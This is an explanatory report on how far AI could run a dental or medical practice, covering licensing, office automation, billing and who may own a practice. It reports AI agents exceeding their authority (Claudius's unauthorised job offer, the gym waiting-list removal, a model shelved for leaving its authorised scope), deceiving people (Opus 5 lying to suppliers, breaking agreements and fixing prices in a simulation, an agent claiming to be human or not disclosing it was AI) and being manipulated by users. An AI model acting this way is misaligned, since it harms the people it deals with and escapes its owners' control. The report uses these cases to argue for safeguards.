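# Whether AI could run a dental or medical practice, and which decisions should stay with licensed people

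## What running a practice involves

A dental or medical practice is an office where licensed people diagnose and treat patients. It is also a small business that has to pay rent, hire staff and bill insurers. Practices now use artificial intelligence (AI) for both kinds of work, with software that answers telephones, drafts notes of visits, suggests billing codes and marks possible decay on X-ray images. Whether AI could run a whole practice depends partly on what the software can do and partly on the law, since every US state reserves much of the work for people who hold a licence. The software's abilities and the legal limits both vary by task, so this section describes the tasks first.

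### Two small offices

A dental practice might have two dentists, one of whom owns it; a hygienist, who cleans teeth and treats gums; three assistants, who prepare the rooms, pass instruments and take X-rays; a receptionist; and a practice manager. The owner both treats patients and is responsible for the business. The *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) lists filling cavities, removing damaged teeth, giving anaesthetics, prescribing drugs and examining X-rays among a dentist's duties. For dentists in private practice, it adds overseeing the bookkeeping, buying equipment and supervising staff. In this practice, the manager does most of the business work, but the owner makes the final decisions on prices, pay and hiring. The other dentist, an employee, decides what treatment to offer her own patients, and the owner would not ordinarily overrule her diagnosis.

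A family doctor's office of similar size needs more people. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, reports research showing that smaller primary care practices have around 5.3 full-time staff per physician, so two physicians would have ten or eleven. These might be a nurse practitioner (a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe), a nurse, four medical assistants, two receptionists, a biller and a manager. The receptionists take calls, check patients in and out and start the billing. The medical assistants measure height, weight and vital signs and briefly ask why the patient has come, as Physicians Practice recommends. The physicians and the nurse practitioner do the rest of the clinical work.

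A family doctor's office and a dental office differ most in how a visit ends. A doctor's visit usually ends in advice, a prescription, a test or a referral. A dentist does much of the treatment by hand, often on the same day, and software that can write a prescription cannot do that work.

### Twenty decisions in one day

I.M. Matters' *Simple conversations help strike staffing balance* (2019) describes a medical practice whose 25 employees wrote each of their tasks on Post-it notes, then worked out who was best placed to do each one. One of the doctors observed that a physician could greet patients at the front desk, but so could other people. The same exercise for the two offices above, over one working day, might produce the list below. All the decisions belong to the dental practice except the two marked otherwise.

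| Time | Decision | Who usually makes it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | Which visits to move when an assistant calls in sick | Manager | Mixed |
| 8:00 | Whether a caller in pain comes in today or on Thursday | Receptionist | Mixed |
| 8:10 | Whether the first patient's insurance is valid, and for what | Receptionist | Managerial |
| 8:30 | Whether the patient needs new X-rays | Dentist | Clinical |
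| 8:40 | Whether a dark patch on the radiograph (the X-ray image) is decay | Dentist | Clinical |
| 8:50 | Whether to offer a filling or a crown | Dentist | Clinical |
| 9:00 | How to numb the tooth, and who gives the injection | Dentist | Clinical |
| 9:15 | When to stop drilling | Dentist | Clinical |
| 10:00 | Which billing code fits the treatment | Manager, from the dentist's notes | Managerial |
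| 10:30 | Whom to see first when the hygienist runs late | Receptionist | Mixed |
| 11:00 | Whether to renew blood-pressure tablets (doctor's office) | Physician or nurse practitioner | Clinical |
| 11:20 | Whether an odd blood result needs a call today (doctor's office) | Physician or nurse practitioner | Clinical |
| 11:45 | Whether to refer a patient whose mouth ulcer has not healed | Dentist | Clinical |
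| 12:30 | Which supplier to buy gloves from | Manager | Managerial |
| 13:00 | Whether a cleaning visit lasts 40 minutes or 60 | Owner | Mixed |
| 14:00 | What to charge patients without insurance | Owner | Managerial |
| 15:00 | Whether to hire a second hygienist | Owner | Managerial |
| 16:00 | How much revenue each dentist should bring in this month | Owner | Mixed |
| 16:30 | Whether to dismiss a patient who keeps missing appointments | Owner | Mixed |
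| 17:00 | Whether to open on Saturdays | Owner | Managerial |

A managerial decision is a choice about the business, such as its hours, prices, hiring or billing. A clinical decision concerns a particular patient's diagnosis, treatment, prescription or referral. A mixed decision is a managerial choice that changes the care patients get. Mixed decisions cause most of the difficulty because they look like office work and people without a licence often make them.

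A caller in pain, for instance, appears on the receptionist's screen as a booking. But toothache with a swollen jaw and trouble swallowing can mean an infection that threatens the airway, which can't wait days for an appointment. A good receptionist knows a few such warning signs and passes the call to a dentist, a step known as escalation. An AI system that books appointments has to make the same judgement, whether or not its buyer thought of it as a clinical product.

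Business decisions can affect patients' care gradually, as when an owner sets the length of cleaning visits. In a 2026 survey by Alta Voice, *New Survey Reveals Wide Gap Between Dentists' and Hygienists' Confidence*, 95% of dentists and owners thought that hygiene appointments allowed enough time to do the work properly, compared with 52% of hygienists. When the schedule slips, 60% of respondents said, full-mouth gum charting, the measurements that reveal gum disease, gets dropped. Alta Voice sells gum-charting software and has an interest in that answer, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, it is plausible that an owner who cuts twenty minutes from visits will leave some patients' gum disease unmeasured, without having made a decision about any particular patient. A monthly revenue target similarly affects borderline choices between a filling and a more expensive crown.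 Dismissing a patient halfway through a root canal is also a business decision that affects care, because it leaves the treatment unfinished.

A few rows of the table could arguably be classified differently. The billing code has to match what the dentist did, so whoever picks it relies on a clinical record. Hiring also affects care when a practice cannot find a hygienist and offers fewer cleanings. Practices hire often. Becker's Dental reports in *How dentists are faring against workforce shortages* that, in an American Dental Association survey for the third quarter of 2025, 32.5% of dentists had recruited for a hygienist's post in the previous three months and 37.5% for an assistant's.

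### What a licence does

Every clinical row lists a licensed clinician in the third column. This is a professional whom the state authorises to give defined kinds of care and can discipline. Most US states require a dentist to hold a degree from an accredited dental school, pass a written national exam and then pass a state or regional exam of practical clinical skills, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

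The licence sets a scope of practice, the acts its holder may perform, which differs by profession and by state. In Colorado a hygienist may clean teeth on her own judgement, while in Alabama a dentist must be present, according to the *Dental Hygiene Practice Act Overview* (2026) from the American Dental Hygienists' Association (ADHA). A dentist who takes on a patient also has a duty to meet the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable dentist in the same situation, even when doing so costs the practice money.

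State boards enforce this duty through discipline. A board can investigate a complaint, restrict what a dentist does, or revoke the dentist's licence and so end their livelihood, regardless of who owns the practice or what the manager wanted. The threat works on people because they have a career to lose. It can't work that way on a software product, though the company that makes the product has a business to lose.

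### How clinicians already delegate

Licensed clinicians have delegated much of their work since long before AI. The simplest method is the standing order, a physician's written instruction that lets a nurse or medical assistant perform a specific task for any patient who meets stated conditions. For example, a standing order might let a nurse give a flu vaccine to any adult without a listed allergy. The physician sets the rule once, and other staff apply it to each patient.

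Dentists and hygienists share the work of numbing a tooth. The dentist examines the patient, makes a diagnosis and authorises the anaesthetic, and the hygienist gives the injection, according to Decisions in Dentistry. Most states require "direct supervision" for this, which means the dentist doesn't have to be in the room but must check the patient before they leave. Nearly every state now lets hygienists give these injections, from Washington State in 1971 to Delaware in 2025. ADHA's *Local Anesthesia Administration by Dental Hygienists* (2025) shows how much their rules differ. Kansas requires 12 hours of training, while Louisiana requires 72 hours and at least 20 injections. Alabama, New York, South Carolina and Texas allow hygienists to give only infiltration injections, which are made close to the tooth, and not nerve blocks, which numb a whole region of the jaw. Several states also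 changed their rules for dental assistants between August 2025 and April 2026, as Busch reports in *What's new with dental assistants in your state?*

Almost every state lets hygienists give the injection, but states have been far slower to let them diagnose. In ADHA's table, only six (Arizona, California, Colorado, Indiana, Maine and Oregon) allow a "dental hygiene diagnosis". The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background paper for a meeting at the American Medical Association (AMA), finds that AI performs best when it retrieves, classifies or summarises information. Reading a radiograph is work of that sort. Software is therefore most useful near the diagnosis and least useful for the injection, even though states delegate the injection to hygienists much more often.

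Nurse practitioners are the main exception. They have "full practice" in 27 states and Washington, D.C., according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*. This means they may diagnose, order tests and prescribe, including controlled drugs, under the authority of the nursing board alone. Other states limit at least one part of their work, often by requiring a career-long agreement with another health provider or career-long supervision by one, according to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Practice Environment* (2026). The full-practice states extended diagnosis and prescribing beyond physicians to people who hold their own licence, have passed an entry test and can lose the right to practise.

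### Three meanings of "AI runs the practice"

How much a practice delegates to AI depends on whether a clinician sees the output before it takes effect. In decision support, a clinician considers the AI's output before deciding, as when a program outlines a suspected cavity and the dentist looks again. An autonomous AI's decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case first. For example, software might renew a prescription and send it straight to the pharmacy.

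An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a gap in the diary, checking the patient's insurance, and sending a text to confirm. An agent isn't necessarily autonomous, since it may have to stop for approval, and an autonomous system may only answer one yes-or-no question. Many steps make the work harder to check. In ordinary decision support, as the Digital Medicine Society notes, a clinician reviews a single recommendation, while newer systems may propose a hypothesis, then tests, then a plan. An early mistake can carry through to a plan that is internally consistent but clinically wrong.

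"AI runs the practice" can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI does the office work, such as answering calls, verifying insurance, drafting claims and ordering gloves, while the owner stays in charge. It can mean that AI manages the staff and the money, which includes setting prices, visit lengths and revenue targets and choosing whom to hire. Or it can mean that AI treats the patients, which includes diagnosing, prescribing and, in a dental practice, drilling.

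A practice could give AI its office work, its management or its clinical care without giving it the others. An owner could have software handle all the telephone calls and claims and keep every other decision. An AI system could renew prescriptions by itself in a practice managed entirely by people. For office work, the main obstacle is whether the software is reliable enough. An AI that directs staff and money faces state rules on who may own and control a practice, and one that treats patients faces the legal definition of practising medicine or dentistry. Some decisions involve more than one kind of work. For example, an agent with authority only over the diary still decides, in effect, how soon a caller with a swollen jaw sees a dentist.

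### How far practices use AI now

Most physicians use AI, but relatively few use it to help with diagnosis. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 ("augmented intelligence" is the association's name for AI). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed applications, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share at 81%, but 72% is the better number because the higher figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing medical research (39%). AI was used by 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, by 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and by 17% to help with diagnosis. Physicians reported their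 own use, and the AMA did not check their answers against what practices had installed.

The estimates for dentists are lower and vary more. The Dental Defence Union, which supports British dental professionals in legal and disciplinary trouble, surveyed 242 of them in 2026. Smail (2026), in *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns*, reports that 46% did not use AI in clinical practice. Among those who did, general chatbots such as ChatGPT were the most common tools, followed by programs that listen to the visit and write the notes. Only 11.3% of all respondents used clinical decision support such as AI-assisted radiography.

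American dentists seem to lean more towards using AI for imaging. *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient, but Draw the Line* (2026), a survey by the American Dental Association's Health Policy Institute, found that 43.3% used AI for at least one task, 22.8% for imaging and diagnostics, and about one in ten at the front desk. Fewer than 5% used it for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% had no plans to. The sample was 552 dentists in private practice, according to Dental Tribune. *How do dental professionals really feel about AI?* (2026) cites a figure of around 40% from the dental supplier Henry Schein. The surveys differ in country, questions and respondents, so the gaps between them mean little. A small survey like the British one may well attract people who already have an opinion about AI.

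These percentages measure the use of AI tools, not how often clinicians read the output carefully or how many decisions take effect without a clinician's review. In the British survey, 58.2% of those who answered the question told the Dental Defence Union that their workplace had no restrictions or guidance on AI. In such a practice, each dentist or hygienist decides alone how far to trust a chatbot, and software can end up making clinical decisions that the owner never chose to delegate.

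## Managing the office: appointments, billing, staff and money

Office work is the easiest part of a practice to hand to software, because most mistakes in it are simple to fix. If an AI agent books a cleaning at the wrong time, the receptionist can move it. Researchers have done large studies of software that writes up visits, but most of the available figures on how well software answers the telephone come from the companies that sell it.

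AI also does some office tasks much better than others. In MedHELM, a set of tests on routine clinical tasks, language models wrote notes well but struggled with administrative workflows. This is probably because a note needs only the conversation, whereas an insurance query may need the patient's record, the insurer's website and a recently changed form. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), which cites these results, draws on interviews with 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI in the United States. It found that AI agents there work under near-total human oversight.

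### Calls, bookings and reminders

An AI telephone agent turns the caller's speech into text, finds their record, works out what kind of visit they need and searches the diary for a gap of the right length. It then offers times, enters the booking and texts a confirmation. The risky step is recognising an urgent call, such as toothache with a swollen jaw. A cautious practice would have the agent transfer complaints, callers who ask for a person, and any call that mentions swelling, bleeding, fever or trouble breathing. A vendor's figure for calls completed without staff can mislead owners, because it includes emergencies that the agent wrongly booked for days later.

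Software can estimate each patient's chance of missing an appointment from data such as past attendance and how far ahead they booked. Staff can then telephone the patients at highest risk. When Chong, Tsai and colleagues tested this at a Singapore hospital (*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Analytics in the Management of Outpatient MRI Appointment No-Shows*, 2020), staff called the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, and missed appointments fell from 19.3% to 15.9%. The comparison was with the previous year, so other changes may have contributed. Text message reminders also work without any prediction. In *Mobile phone messaging reminders for attendance at healthcare appointments* (Gurol-Urganci and colleagues, 2013), attendance was 78.6% among patients who got a text and 67.8% among those who got no reminder. A small practice that sends no reminders should probably start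 with text messages.

The agent also handles recalls, the invitations to patients who are due for a check-up. It lists everyone whose last cleaning or blood test is older than the interval in their record, writes to them and books those who reply. A clinician still has to choose the interval, because a patient with gum disease may need a cleaning every three months instead of every six.

### Insurance, notes and claims

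To check insurance, an AI agent queries the insurer electronically, reads the reply and estimates what the planned treatment will cost the patient. Dental plans complicate the estimate with annual spending caps, waiting periods and limits on how often they will pay for the same treatment. When the reply is ambiguous, a staff member has to call the insurer.

Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. In the AMA's 2024 survey on prior authorisation, physicians reported about 39 requests each per week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. The agent looks up the insurer's criteria, pulls the matching facts from the patient's record, completes the form and checks for an answer. If the insurer refuses, it can draft an appeal. A clinician still has to vouch for the medical facts, because an agent whose task is to win approval may describe the patient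 as sicker than the record supports.

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, have the best evidence of any office AI, and they save a little time on each visit. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, cites a study in which clinicians spent 20% less time on documentation, a saving of two minutes per appointment. That comes to forty minutes a day for a doctor who sees twenty patients. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, cites a study of 45 clinicians in which the median saving was 2.6 minutes per appointment and after-hours work on records fell by 29.3%. mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* reports that a study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres found only modest time savings.

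The clinician has to read and correct each draft, which uses up some of the time saved. GAO warns that few independent studies have measured the accuracy of these tools. Some of the tools also keep no recording, so a practice that doubts a note can't compare it with what the patient said.

After the visit, coding software reads the note, picks standard codes for the diagnosis and the service, and builds the claim. A human coder usually reviews the suggested codes, but GAO reports that newer tools may assign codes autonomously. The only accuracy figure in its briefing, more than 95% at a system of five hospitals, comes from a software developer. Even if that figure is right, up to one code in twenty could be wrong, and a biller has to find the errors before the insurer does.

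Errors also accumulate as a claim is processed. If checking the insurance, writing the note, choosing the code, filling in the claim and posting the payment each go right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one claim in ten will contain an error. Linked agents can do worse than this. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical agents that rarely invented facts when working alone, but did so at rates approaching 14% when researchers joined them into a pipeline.

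### Stock, payroll, hiring and prices

Payroll needs AI least, since ordinary software has calculated wages and tax for decades. An agent can collect the clock-in times, ask staff about gaps and prepare the payments for the owner to approve. It can also compare the supplies in stock with the coming week's appointments and draft an order, which the manager checks if the quantities look odd.

In hiring, an agent can write the advertisement, sort the replies, arrange interviews and check licence numbers against the state board's register. The owner should still meet the candidates and choose. The agent can also compare each fee with the cost of materials and wages, and propose changes. Many practices can change few of their fees, because their contracts with insurers fix most of what they can charge. Their owners mainly decide what uninsured patients pay.

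There is little independent research on these four tasks in dental and medical offices. *Optimizing Dental Practice Performance Through Artificial Intelligence* (Dockins, Lingerfelt and Moyer, 2026) reviews successful and unsuccessful uses of AI in dental scheduling, operations, marketing and finance, and concludes that AI supplements human expertise. More detailed evidence on stock, staff and prices comes from experiments in which AI agents ran shops.

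### What happened when AI ran a shop

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran one of the first of these tests with Andon Labs, a San Francisco firm that evaluates AI agents. In *Project Vend*, Claude managed a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

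Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and compare suppliers online. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

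A second agent, which Anthropic installed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This suggests that a practice may gain little from having a second AI supervise the first unless the two fail in different ways.

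Claudius also remained easy to fool. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee was now the chief executive. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal got their own machine, they manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

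Claudius, the AI running a vending machine in Anthropic's office, could not pay for anything, so a person checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals, although *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the project's premise as a business with no human input.

Andon Labs tests the same skills in simulation with Vending-Bench. When it launched the benchmark in late 2024, every model failed, and the best one emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime, according to the French news report *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder second version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent's score is the money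 it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

In a competitive version of the test in July 2026, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is less than a fifth of the human estimate, though price competition would lower anyone's takings. Its methods are more worrying than its score. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. Some of those agreements were to fix prices, which would be illegal between two dental practices even if neither kept to them.

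In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop run by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. It gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired two people. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported, and had trouble with permits.

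Employers will be most interested in Luna's record on hiring and dismissal. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it responded with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the replacement Luna recommended had missed the first interview.

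Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini model in charge of a café in Stockholm, and it had similar trouble with stock. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites the Associated Press as reporting that in about its first month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. The agent set up the electricity, placed job advertisements and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon employee blamed its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, because orders that had dropped out of the window no longer affected its decisions.

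By September 2026, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot relays. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so rent could explain most of the fall if it came out of that budget. Andon Labs has since offered its software to other businesses under the name Pion, as a research preview with a waiting list. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Andon's projects were still losing money at the launch. But Andon says in the French report that the best models could run vending machines at a profit by late 2025, and that the shop and the café improved as new models came out.

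The profits and losses are only weak evidence of how an AI would manage a practice's finances, because Luna had to invent a shop and find customers, whereas the manager of an established practice inherits patients, suppliers and a working appointment diary. The kinds of mistake are more relevant. An agent that loses track of its own attendance policy could also lose track of a rule about which callers need a dentist today. A dental office could use the café's extra gloves, but duplicate orders of an anaesthetic with a short shelf life could expire before they were used.

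An AI agent that is eager to please customers could do more damage in a practice than in a shop. A patient who wants an early refill or a backdated letter has a stronger motive to deceive the agent than an office worker who wants a cheap tungsten cube. Even discounts are risky, because a practice that routinely waives the patient's share of a Medicare bill can break federal law.

The Next Web reports that John Torous and Jill Noorily, two staff members from a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs from Luna's shop while Luna was offline. The clerk had no authority to take payment by any method. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A practice that depends on an agent needs staff who can still open the diary, find a record and take a payment when the agent stops working.

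### Overbooking, billing and production targets

Software can also make mixed decisions. A clinic that uses predicted no-shows to overbook might give two patients the same 9:00 slot because each has a 40% chance of not coming. If both come, one must wait. A patient who arrives on time has a 60% chance of the other patient coming too, and therefore a 30% chance of a long wait if either is equally likely to be seen first. A patient with a good attendance record gets a slot to herself. People with shift work, no car or no childcare miss more appointments, so the waiting falls mainly on them.

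In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied scheduling based on predicted no-shows at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of not attending. Under the standard method, which minimises the combined cost of patients' waiting and the clinic's idle time and overtime, Black patients waited roughly 30% longer than others. When the researchers changed the objective to reduce waiting for whichever racial group was expected to wait longest, the disparity disappeared at little extra cost. A practice owner could also avoid the problem by using the prediction only to decide whom to phone with a reminder.

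AI scribes may lead a practice to bill more for exactly the same visit. American insurers pay for most office visits by level, from 1 to 5, depending on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. A scribe records details that a hurried doctor would leave out, and the fuller note can support a level 4 or 5 bill, as Advisory Board (2026) explains.

The best single study, from the University of California San Francisco, is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the units Medicare uses to price services), worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients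 a week, so part of the gain came from extra visits. The study can't show whether the rest reflects more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified). Physicians chose whether to use the tool, which may also have affected the result.

Other estimates vary with who makes them. The study of five academic centres found a gain of at least $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year. According to HLTH (2026), one vendor advertises roughly $13,000 in recovered revenue per clinician, more than four times the UCSF figure. Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding*, also a vendor's account, describes an eight-week pilot in which level 4 visits by established patients rose from 41% to 45% and level 5 visits from 3% to 5%. The clinicians had no coding assistant, so the fuller notes alone may have caused the shift.

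Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found larger changes at six health systems that had adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. Scribes can't account for the whole increase, because the period starts before most of the systems could have used them widely and the coding rules changed in 2021. The analysis also has no comparison group. Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely and suggests that doctors may previously have billed too little.

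Hospitals and insurers disagree about how AI scribes affect billing. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about scribes unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population. Blue Health Intelligence, a data firm linked to Blue Cross insurers, attributes about $2.3 billion in extra spending to more aggressive AI-enabled coding, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. Neither side is neutral, because hospitals gain from higher codes and insurers pay for them. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes raise coding intensity. Her remark and the UCSF result make some increase likely. It is still unclear how large the increase is and whether the higher codes are accurate.

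Trilliant puts the difference in payment between neighbouring codes at $10 to $40. If an AI scribe moved a tenth of visits up one level at a family practice with 8,000 visits a year, the practice would collect $8,000 to $32,000 more, some of it from patients who pay a percentage of the bill. Insurers have begun to respond. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* reports that since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher level. A sensible owner would compare the mix of levels before and after buying a scribe, and ask a coder to grade a sample of notes without seeing the software's answer.

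Production targets can push dentists toward treatment more directly. Dentists can reasonably disagree about whether to treat small areas of decay, and patients can rarely judge the advice. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended an unnecessary filling. Dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free time, were more likely to do so. The experiment did not test revenue targets, but a target gives a dentist with a quiet week a similar reason to recommend more treatment.

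In a case against Kool Smiles, a chain of children's dental clinics, and Benevis, the company that managed them, the US Department of Justice alleged that the clinics disciplined "unproductive" dentists, paid bonuses for revenue, and billed Medicaid for unnecessary baby root canals, crowns and extractions. The companies settled for $23.9 million in 2018 without a finding of liability.

An AI agent could apply this kind of pressure more steadily than a human manager. It could compare each dentist's revenue with the target every hour, or give the longest appointments to whoever recommends the most crowns. Either practice could encourage overtreatment even if no one told the agent to overtreat patients. Some states limit how far a management company may influence such choices. An owner who sets targets could reduce the risk by keeping individual dentists' revenue out of the agent's instructions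 and having another dentist review a sample of treatment plans.

### Duties that need an accountable person

A practice, or a named person in it, keeps some legal duties whatever software it uses. When a practice bills an insurer, it is stating that it provided the service. For federal programmes such as Medicare, the False Claims Act penalises false claims made "knowingly", which includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies. The penalties include triple the government's losses. An owner who never checks the software that assigns billing codes could therefore be liable without having intended to cheat anyone.

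Federal privacy law requires a practice to name an official responsible for its privacy policies, sign a written contract with any vendor that handles patients' information on the practice's behalf, and notify patients promptly after a breach. Pasting a patient's record into a public chatbot can violate these rules.

Controlled drugs have the strictest rules. A prescriber must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and the practice must keep records of the controlled drugs it stores and count its stock at least every two years. To prescribe these drugs electronically, the prescriber must use two-factor authentication and may not share the credentials. An AI agent can prepare the inventory but shouldn't have access to the prescriber's credentials.

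Employment law applies to the employer, however it makes its decisions. During Project Vend, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard its fridge, well below California's minimum wage, and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna nearly broke labour laws. People reviewed Luna's recommendation before anyone lost a job, and Andon Labs was the formal employer. In 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone, so a dental practice there would also need a person to review any dismissal an agent recommends. That person should check the employee's record and hear their explanation, since a late arrival might be connected with an illness or disability that the agent has no information about.

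### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also competently do something that nobody authorised. Claudius had no authority to employ anyone when it made its offer to the guard. The Next Web mentions an agent that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list because the booking system allowed it to. A dental booking system with the same flaw would let an agent get its patient an earlier appointment by cancelling someone else's.

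More capable models have not solved this problem. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI has the staff and equipment to find this out before release, but a practice with ten employees does not. The practice should therefore assume that an agent will sometimes overstep, and should limit in advance the damage it can do.

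A spending limit is the simplest protection. The practice can give the agent a card with a low limit and a list of approved suppliers, and have the manager approve any purchase over the limit or from another supplier. A limit on quantities helps too, because an order for 3,000 gloves may cost too little to reach the spending limit.

Restricting the agent's access matters more. A booking agent needs to see free slots and add appointments, but it doesn't need to read clinical notes, delete other people's bookings, change bank details or send prescriptions. The practice should set these limits in the software's permissions as well as in the agent's written instructions, because Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself, and a caller may persuade an agent to break a rule.

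Logs should record each action, the information the agent had at the time and who approved the action, so that the practice can find out what went wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the logs, and someone has to read them. A manager who checks twenty bookings and ten claims every Friday will catch a repeated error within weeks, but might miss a single dangerous one.

A practice would also have to decide which actions should wait for approval. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the café's agent wasted the time of people who had never agreed to take part, such as suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" and police who were sent a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. He argues that a person should approve outbound actions that affect others. Requiring approval for every appointment reminder would cancel most of the savings. A practice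 could send routine confirmations automatically and have a person review refunds, unusual orders, warnings to staff and any message about a patient's symptoms or results before they go out.

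## Who may own and control a practice

An AI agent that answers a practice's telephones or drafts its claims does so on behalf of the practice's owner. In most US states, the owner must be a licensed clinician or a company owned by licensed clinicians. This requirement comes from the corporate practice doctrine, which bars unlicensed people and ordinary companies from owning or controlling the professional side of a practice. Courts and legislatures developed the doctrine to restrain businesses that employed doctors, long before software could manage an office, but it now also limits how far a technology company could run a practice through AI.

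### The reasons for the rule

California's ban on the corporate practice of medicine dates from the early 20th century, and the state wrote it into statute in 1980, according to *Continuing Activity in Application of California’s Corporate Practice of Medicine Prohibition* (2026), the law firm Mintz's review of recent cases. The early court decisions aimed to protect patients from commercial exploitation. Doctors also campaigned for the rule. *Medical, Inc*, an article from Duquesne University's law school, attributes the continued push against corporate control largely to lobbying by the American Medical Association.

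A dentist owes loyalty to the patient, but a company's directors answer to its shareholders, and these duties can conflict when a crown would earn more than a filling. The doctrine also protects clinicians' independent judgement, because an employer can influence a diagnosis without giving an order. Jonas Pologe, an emergency doctor in Oregon, told NPR he feared that a management company could stop giving shifts to a doctor who complained (*Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*, 2026).

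### How the states differ

States apply the doctrine to dentists mainly through their dental practice acts, which define dentistry and who may practise it. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says in its proposal *Model Legislation* that all but five states at least nominally restrict corporate dentistry.

Texas requires the owners, directors and shareholders of a dental corporation to hold a licence for the service it provides, according to Mondaq's *Trust Me, This Will Only Hurt a Little Bit*. In Florida, only dentists licensed in the state, or corporations made up entirely of such dentists, may own a dental practice, as Fox Rothschild's *Florida’s Corporate Practice of Dentistry* (2025) explains. Others may lease equipment to a Florida dentist but may not control its use during treatment. That restriction could affect a company that leases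 out a dental robot but keeps the ability to operate it remotely.

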